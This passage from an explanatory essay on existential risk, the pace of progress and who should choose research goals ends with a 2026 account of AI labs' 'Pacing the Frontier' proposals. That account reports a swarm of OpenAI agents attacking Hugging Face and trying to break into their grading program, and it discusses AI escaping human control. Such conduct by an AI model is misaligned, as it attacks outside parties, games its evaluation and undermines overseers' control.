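*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) goes further and argues that going slowly usually makes things worse. It begins with state risk, the danger of living with technologies that already exist. Each year of a nuclear stand-off carries some chance of another incident like the one on B-59. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year and nothing changes, the risk over 1,000 years is about 63 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for the urn, but with years in place of discoveries, so here it is an argument against standing still.

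In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. A civilisation that develops twice as fast spends half as long at each level, and so faces half the risk there. If advanced technology eventually makes the world safe, speed helps because safety comes sooner. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain in the long run and speed makes no difference. Slowing down does not improve the odds of long-term survival in either case. They add that if a disaster returned the world to 1924, people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again, and with enough repetitions they would presumably fail to survive one.

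Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why risk might fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more for safety. Risk then rises at first and later falls, as air pollution has in many rich countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In this model, growth makes people safer through stricter policy, so the model offers no support to people who want technology without regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version tied danger to consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now tie danger to both technology and policy, and think this answers his objection.

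The gains from speed in their own example are modest. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 per cent. That would be well worth having if haste did no harm, but even a little harm would cancel it.

Such harm could come from transition risk, the danger of introducing new technologies, which is what the urn represents. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version a number *ζ* (zeta) describes how the danger depends on speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the risk per year by 2^*ζ* but halves the number of years, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ* − 1):

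| *ζ* | Total risk when progress is twice as fast | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halved | The danger comes only from living with existing technology |
| 1 | Unchanged | Each discovery is equally risky at any speed |
| 2 | Doubled | Discoveries are riskier when they arrive close together |

The argument from pace amounts to claiming that *ζ* is greater than 1, because a government with fifty open cases handles each one worse than a government with five. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good policy can make speed safer even then, partly because some protection covers several dangers at once. One system that tests sewage for new diseases works as well for ten laboratories as for one, though every laboratory has to buy other protection, such as safety cabinets, for itself.

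Their result assumes that policy is as good as it can be, given how much people care about the future. They also give an example of what can happen otherwise, in which safety measures improve with time regardless of how fast technology grows. The yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time in years. If technology grows slowly, say as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. This extreme case expresses the argument from pace mathematically, although the paper mostly argues for the other side.

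So the disagreement is largely about how institutions behave. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that the falling part of the curve may never arrive if something such as poor coordination prevents it. In the revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping, but it doesn't show that the safest rate is ten times today's. The slow pace of some institutions, such as drug regulators that need 15 days' notice for a meeting, gives some reason to doubt that it is.

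The dominant kind of risk also differs between technologies. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he thinks of the precipice as a uniquely dangerous stretch of a journey, not a cliff from which one can and should pull back. For nuclear weapons, which have existed for eighty years, it seems right to get through that stretch quickly. For technologies that nobody has made yet, the danger lies mostly in how people introduce them.

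### Whether AI could supply some of the wisdom

If institutions are the slow part, AI could perhaps speed them up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that the tools are in wide use before research accelerates much further. They also want governments to remove rules that make such tools needlessly hard to use. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, on the grounds that AI might otherwise speed up technology more than good thinking.

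Researchers have early results for three of the skills involved. In forecasting, Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a system in 2024 that was nearly as accurate as the combined predictions of people on forecasting websites, with a Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149 (lower is better). Later models have done better. In deliberation, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model read the opinions of small groups in Britain and write a statement that each group could endorse. Participants preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. In ethics, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column.

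The three results measure very different things. The forecasting score compares predictions with what happened. The mediator study measures whether people liked a statement, which is close to what a mediator is for. The ethics study measures only whether readers found the advice impressive. Good moral advice is sometimes unwelcome, and a model trained on such ratings would learn to tell people what they already half believed. Developers already struggle with this fault, known as sycophancy, on questions with right answers.

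Wisdom would be much easier to train or buy if someone could check it, and some of its four parts are easier to check than others.

Foresight is the easiest part of wisdom to train into AI, at least over short periods, because developers can score month-ahead forecasts twelve times a year. Long-range forecasts take much longer to score. If someone had forecast in 1923 what leaded petrol would do to children, it would have taken about fifty years to check whether they were right. Skill at short-range forecasting may carry over to long-range forecasting, but nobody has had time to test this.

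Correction is also fairly easy to measure, by counting the years between a good warning and a response. AI might help most here, because much of the work is plain labour, such as reading new studies, noticing that cases of an odd illness cluster near a factory, drafting a rule and answering 40,000 public comments on it.

Restraint is hard to evaluate because, when no disaster follows, people can't easily tell whether restraint prevented one. The dangers that worried the scientists at Asilomar never appeared, and in 1977 nobody could tell whether the precautions had prevented them or had been unnecessary. Laboratories later dropped many of the precautions and the dangers still didn't appear, which made it likely that the original fears had been too great. Relaxing precautions to test whether they are needed would be too dangerous with a technology that can destroy a city.

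There is no agreed way to score a choice of ends. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now, and they still disagree. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, has long worried that because people can't say what makes philosophical reasoning good, they may be unable to train machines to do it, or to notice if a machine does it badly. The evidence from research gives this worry some support, because models have done best on tasks that can be scored quickly. If that pattern holds, AI will speed up discovery sooner than it speeds up judgement about what to do with the discoveries.

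One partial test would be to train a model only on text from before 1925, give it the testimony from the conference on leaded petrol, and ask it what the government should do. With a few hundred such decisions, developers could compare models with one another and with the officials who made the decisions. They would have to grade the answers using hindsight, which is imperfect because a bad decision can turn out well, but this would still be better than asking readers which advice they liked.

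Buying wisdom raises the same difficulty, since a buyer who can't recognise good advice can't tell which adviser to pay. Buyers may also not want good advice. For about forty years the leading American expert on lead and health was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory was funded by the lead and motor industries. He was a competent scientist, and his assurances that ordinary exposure was harmless were very useful to his sponsors. An AI adviser that serves whoever pays for it could produce such reassurance in any quantity. A public adviser that everyone can question would be safer, though someone would still have to act on its advice. Henderson's forecast in 1925 was about as good as forecasts get, yet leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades.

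AI can still help. A government that got reliable warnings ten years earlier, and could draft and compare responses in a week, would be considerably wiser than today's. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are probably right that decisions will still depend on how fast people think and on institutions' schedules, as long as people make them.

### Choosing the order of discoveries

Since speeding up all technologies and slowing them all down both have drawbacks, Bostrom recommends changing the order in which they arrive. His 2002 principle of *differential technological development* is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up protective ones. This makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a vaccine, for example, helps much more if it arrives before the disease.

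If a dangerous technique arrived in year 5 and a defence against it in year 8, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster in each year between them, the total risk would be about 6 per cent. Delaying the technique by a year and bringing the defence forward by a year would cut the gap to one year and the risk to 2 per cent, without changing the overall pace of research.

A general speed-up may not have the same effect. If all the work became ten times faster, the gap would shrink to about four months. But suppose three of the eight years needed for the defence are clinical trials, which can't go any faster. The technique then arrives after half a year and the defence after three and a half, so the gap is still three years. Ten times as many dangerous techniques would also arrive each year, so many such gaps would be open at once. Defences often need trials, factories and public consent, while an attacker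 needs none of these, so automated research could favour attack unless someone deliberately steers it towards defence.

Bostrom gives some examples he considers fairly obvious. Researchers shouldn't work on biological weapons, or on using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make bombs easier to build in return for slightly cheaper nuclear power. They should think twice before speeding up machines that synthesise DNA, and they should develop better ways to detect disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. The same principle underlies proposals to slow AI development while safety research catches up.

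All of this depends on foresight. Bostrom points out that the policy makes no sense if the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so he suggests imagining that the balls have textures that give clues to their colours. He also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others with it.

Early clues about where a discovery will lead are often poor. Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than anyone alive, yet his dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" was out of date within a day. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The United States could have dropped leaded petrol in a week in 1923. By 1965, when the geochemist Clair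 Patterson showed how much lead ordinary Americans were carrying in their bodies, nearly every car in the country ran on leaded petrol.

Protective technologies can also make harmful ones easier to develop. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to design medicines, reported changing their software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and several new compounds that it predicted would be deadlier. Their model for predicting toxicity was a protective technology, and changing its purpose took very little work.

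Banning a line of research takes more foresight than funding protective measures, however. To justify a ban, a government has to know a good deal about where the research leads, and a mistaken ban may give up something as valuable as insulin. A funder can pay for sewage monitoring, better ventilation and quicker vaccine factories without knowing which germ will cause the next epidemic, and if no epidemic comes, the funder loses some money. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who doubt the case for slowing research in general, agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well do more for safety than changing the speed of all research.

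## Who should decide once machines judge as well

A funder who pays for sewage monitoring before faster gene synthesis has decided which discoveries should come first. So far, people have made such decisions. If AI systems came to choose questions and recognise important results as well as the best human judges, anyone who still wanted people in charge could no longer argue that machines judge worse. They could still make the authority claim, which is that the choice belongs to people however well machines judge.

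### The premises of the authority claim

Its defenders rely on three premises:

1. The people who will live with the results of research should choose its ends.
2. Someone must be answerable for the choice.
3. A mistaken handover to machines may be hard to reverse.

The premise about consequences applies ordinary democratic thinking to research. American children breathed leaded petrol fumes for decades, and neither they nor their parents had any say in it. A wiser committee in 1925 would have spared them the lead, but their health would still have depended on whether strangers decided wisely.

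However, the premise favours those affected over everyone else, including the scientists, officials and companies who choose most research now, rather than people over machines. In 1990 the Commission on Health Research for Development estimated that about 5 per cent of the world's spending on health research went to the problems of developing countries, which had about 93 per cent of the years of life lost to preventable deaths. The people who decided how to spend that money were mostly not the ones who were dying.

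A machine might do better by predicting what those affected would choose. But even a perfect opinion poll wouldn't entitle a government to cancel an election, partly because voters also use elections to remove governments.

That power of removal is part of answerability. A decision-maker is answerable if others can demand reasons and then impose a penalty or take the power away. An AI system can give reasons, though they may not be what produced its choice. Its owner can switch it off, but nobody knows whether any penalty would matter to it. People often answer for decisions they didn't make, though. A health minister could let a system allocate the research budget and resign if it did badly. This would be fair only if she had enough information and power to intervene. Otherwise she would be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an automated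 system she barely controlled. So answerability requires a person with real control over the system, but that person doesn't have to make every choice.

A mistaken handover is more dangerous if people cannot undo it. Suppose a country hands its research choices to a system for 30 years. There is a 90 per cent chance that the system judges well and the country gains 10 units a year, and a 10 per cent chance that the system has a hidden flaw and the country loses 50 units a year.

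- If the handover is permanent, the expected gain is 30 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) = 120.
- If people notice the flaw and take back control after five years, it is 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 250 = 245.

Being able to reverse the handover is worth 125 units here, so the country should be willing to spend up to that much to keep that ability, for instance by training scientists it doesn't strictly need. But both totals are positive, so the example supports delegating reversibly rather than refusing to delegate.

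A flaw in an AI system's judgement could be hard to notice. According to a comment on *The checklist*, an Alignment Forum essay about succeeding at AI safety, people could defer to AI systems only if the systems were philosophically competent and really tried on questions that people can hardly check. It is often this hard to check a system's judgement about which research is worth doing, because a system with slightly wrong priorities might produce excellent work for decades.

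### Well-ordered science

If those affected should choose the ends, someone has to explain how millions of people could choose anything so complicated. Philip Kitcher, whose model of dividing workers between two approaches came earlier, attempted this in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He rejected a simple vote on research projects, which he called "vulgar democracy", because voters would often not know what the projects could do for them. He imagined an ideal deliberation instead:

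1. People who represent the different perspectives in a society say what they want from research.
2. Scientists explain what various lines of research could offer, and the representatives listen to one another's needs. Many change their minds, and Kitcher calls the result "tutored preferences".
3. The representatives agree on how much each possible outcome matters, or vote if they can't agree.
4. Experts estimate how likely each project is to bring about each outcome.
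5. The representatives settle on a budget and a set of projects, and rule out methods that are morally unacceptable.

Science is *well-ordered*, in Kitcher's sense, if its actual priorities match those that this process would produce. He didn't propose that anyone hold the whole discussion. A machine that reached the same priorities by itself would therefore satisfy the definition.

One objection is that the public knows too little science. Tutoring is meant to deal with this, and small groups have learned the science they needed. In the late 1980s AIDS activists in America came to understand clinical trials well enough to criticise rules that kept many patients out, and won seats on the committees that planned the trials. They were unusually motivated, but the Danish Board of Technology had some success with ordinary citizens. In 1987 it had a lay panel question experts on gene technology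 and write a report, after which parliament kept genetically modified animals out of a national research programme. Such panels can learn a subject in a few weekends, though what they learn depends a good deal on who picks the experts.

Basic research is harder to fit into Kitcher's scheme. Polanyi would say that no representative in 1905, however well tutored, could have asked for what came of relativity. Kitcher can answer that representatives may value understanding for its own sake and set aside a share of the budget for scientists to spend as they like. That answer works for dividing the budget, but it gives representatives little say over how scientists spend their share, which is where Polanyi's argument is most convincing.

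At least one institution already works partly this way. The James Lind Alliance, a British body, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to rank unanswered questions about an illness. In 2013, it and the Alzheimer's Society took more than 4,000 questions about dementia from the public and reduced them to ten. The top question was which kinds of care best keep people independent, and most of the others also concerned care and support. The exercise covered only one group of illnesses, and funders were free to ignore its ranking.

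The more worrying problem is that nobody can observe an ideal deliberation, so anyone in power can claim to know how it would come out. AI systems would make such claims more plausible without making them easier to check. A government could partly check them by recording the system's answers on, say, 200 decisions, then holding real panels on 20 of those decisions chosen at random. If the panels often disagreed with the system, the government would have to explain which panels had been poorly informed.

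### The case for delegation

Real panels take months, and people can die because of the delay. If a treatment would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and better choices would bring it two years sooner, insisting on the slower method would lead to 20,000 more deaths. Those patients are among the people who bear the consequences, so by the authority claim's own premise they have a reason to want whichever judge is best.

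Experts have often been reluctant to accept methods that predict more accurately than they do. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical rules. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only 6 to 16 per cent. Many clinicians did not use such rules until decades after they became available.

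If machines judged only as well as people, delegating decisions to them would save time and salaries but wouldn't improve the decisions. The argument that delegation would save lives is therefore strongest where machines judge better than people, or where waiting for human judges holds up research.

Defenders of delegation also doubt that formal human control is worth much. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The radiologists were trained for this task and looked at the evidence themselves. A research director with two minutes for each of 240 proposals a day would probably resist a bad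 suggestion less often, and their approval of the machine's choices would be a formality.

Adding a competent person can make an AI's decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The losses came where the AI was better than the people, while the combination usually helped where the people were better.

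Most of these studies, however, used questions with a right answer, such as whether a tumour is present. Whether a country should put early diagnosis ahead of better nursing isn't such a question, and predicting the results of each option accurately doesn't give anyone the right to choose between them. The evidence supports letting machines make predictions, and it suggests a compromise in which people choose the ends and machines work out how to achieve them.

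### Whether people can set ends and leave the means

Suppose a government tells a research system to reduce deaths from dementia. That sounds like a clear end, but the system has to turn it into questions that someone can investigate:

| Sub-question | Who would gain most | When recorded deaths might fall |
|---|---|---|
| How can more people avoid dementia? | People now in middle age | In decades |
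| Which drugs slow the disease early on? | People with an early diagnosis | In several years |
| How can doctors prevent fatal pneumonia in late dementia? | People with advanced dementia, if they want to live longer | In a year or two |
| Which deaths should doctors attribute to dementia? | Nobody | At once |

Each sub-question changes the goal in a different way. Prevention is promising because the *Lancet* commission on dementia estimated in 2024 that about 45 per cent of cases are linked to 14 risk factors that people could change, such as hearing loss and high blood pressure. But the benefits arrive long after the minister has retired, so a system with a five-year target would do better to work on pneumonia. In 2010 Jane Givens and colleagues found that nursing-home residents with advanced dementia lived longer if they received antibiotics for suspected pneumonia, but were no more comfortable.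 Some families would welcome the extra months, while others would dread them. The question about recording deaths is also reasonable, because changes to official coding have raised the number of deaths attributed to dementia in England and Wales.

None of the four addresses independence, which the patients and carers put first in 2013. Someone who judged the system only by deaths would never notice the omission.

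A better goal might be more years that people with dementia would think worth having. This rules out the worst choices, but someone still has to decide how to measure a worthwhile year, what to do about patients who can no longer say what they think, and how to compare a year for a person of 60 with one for a person of 90. The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people can't settle their goals before considering how to reach them, because they find out what they want partly by seeing what it takes to get it.

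The compromise can still work in a different form. Most choices in a dementia programme, such as which antibody to use or how many mice to test, don't affect who benefits. Machines could make those choices, and people would decide wherever the options would help different groups or replace the stated goal with another. There might be ten such decisions in a thousand, few enough for people to understand. If the system itself reports which decisions need people, it could leave out an awkward one, so outsiders would have to inspect a sample of the other 990.

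### What each arrangement needs

People have proposed several ways to keep control, and each one has conditions that may not hold:

| Arrangement | What people decide | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Human veto | Whether each project goes ahead | Few enough proposals to study, and reviewers who would recognise a bad one |
| Reserved fields | Which subjects are off limits to machines | A boundary that inspectors can check |
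| Public panels | Ends and shares of the budget | Time, balanced evidence and a funder who has to respond |
| Outside auditors | Whether an organisation follows its rules | Access, independence and power to stop the work |
| Limit on pace | How soon the next step may begin | A measure of capability, and rivals who obey too |

A veto suits dangerous experiments, because they are rare and wrongly refusing one usually does less harm than wrongly approving one. But it cannot help a good project that the machine never proposes.

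Reserving a field for humans works best when the boundary is easy to see. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and parliament made this law in 1990. Inspectors can easily check a limit set in days. But the rule restricted scientists very little until 2016, when laboratories first managed to grow embryos for nearly that long, and some scientists soon asked for a longer limit. A clear boundary around "questions about what research is for" would be much harder to draw.

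Auditors can have excellent access and still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. They had found serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

The remaining arrangement, a limit on pace, became a political question in 2026.

### The calls to pace AI development

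On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

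The signatories wanted mechanisms to slow automated research, but were not asking anyone to use them yet. They also disagreed about these mechanisms, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse (Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*).

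They wanted government help because AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios put it in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each company gains more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett had already proposed that a company whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause some of its work and the others would pause too, but this needs a way to make sure that they do.

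Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

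1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks if developers used it well. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that pacing would allow time for public deliberation. Kitcher's representatives would need time, among other things, but none of the three steps includes a meeting for them.

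Critics focused on who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning and preparing to sell shares. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspected a commercial motive. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had for a year accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would keep out smaller competitors. A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, and a company in the lead also loses by waiting. But the critics' point matters for accountability, because the public can't vote Amodei out.

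He had moved some way towards them by 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and a link between progress and safety. Under the proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block training as well as release. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone used it to advance the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that a company could pass only with matching safety improvements, but Amodei didn't suggest what they should be.

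A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed instead in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that even an AI system that shares people's values could escape human control if it became too much more intelligent than people. This argument is close to the authority claim, because it doesn't depend on the machine judging badly.

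OpenAI would judge capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

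According to Diario TI, the two plans differ mainly in who decides: companies by agreement in OpenAI's, and the law in Amodei's. Altman and Brockman write that society must choose how far AI should exceed people, but they give governments no specific role. Amodei's plan makes decision-makers more accountable, because legislators can question an agency and change its powers. Both plans aim mainly to avoid an irreversible mistake, and neither shows how the people affected would choose what the research is for.

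By early December, most of the practical results were voluntary. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Anthropic had let in evaluators and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though it continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also planned to try its own waiting period, but for only 14 days (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). If a company produced a new generation every 120 days and stopped all work on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The real delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working.

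thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's plan but doubts that the audits would have teeth. He adds that evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

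President Trump has argued that rules should be lighter because China could catch up. Chinese critics have called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the American lead while companies slow down, but these are unlikely to make China more willing to cooperate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good anyway. How long America could safely slow down alone depends on the size of its lead, which thezvi thinks is larger than Amodei does.
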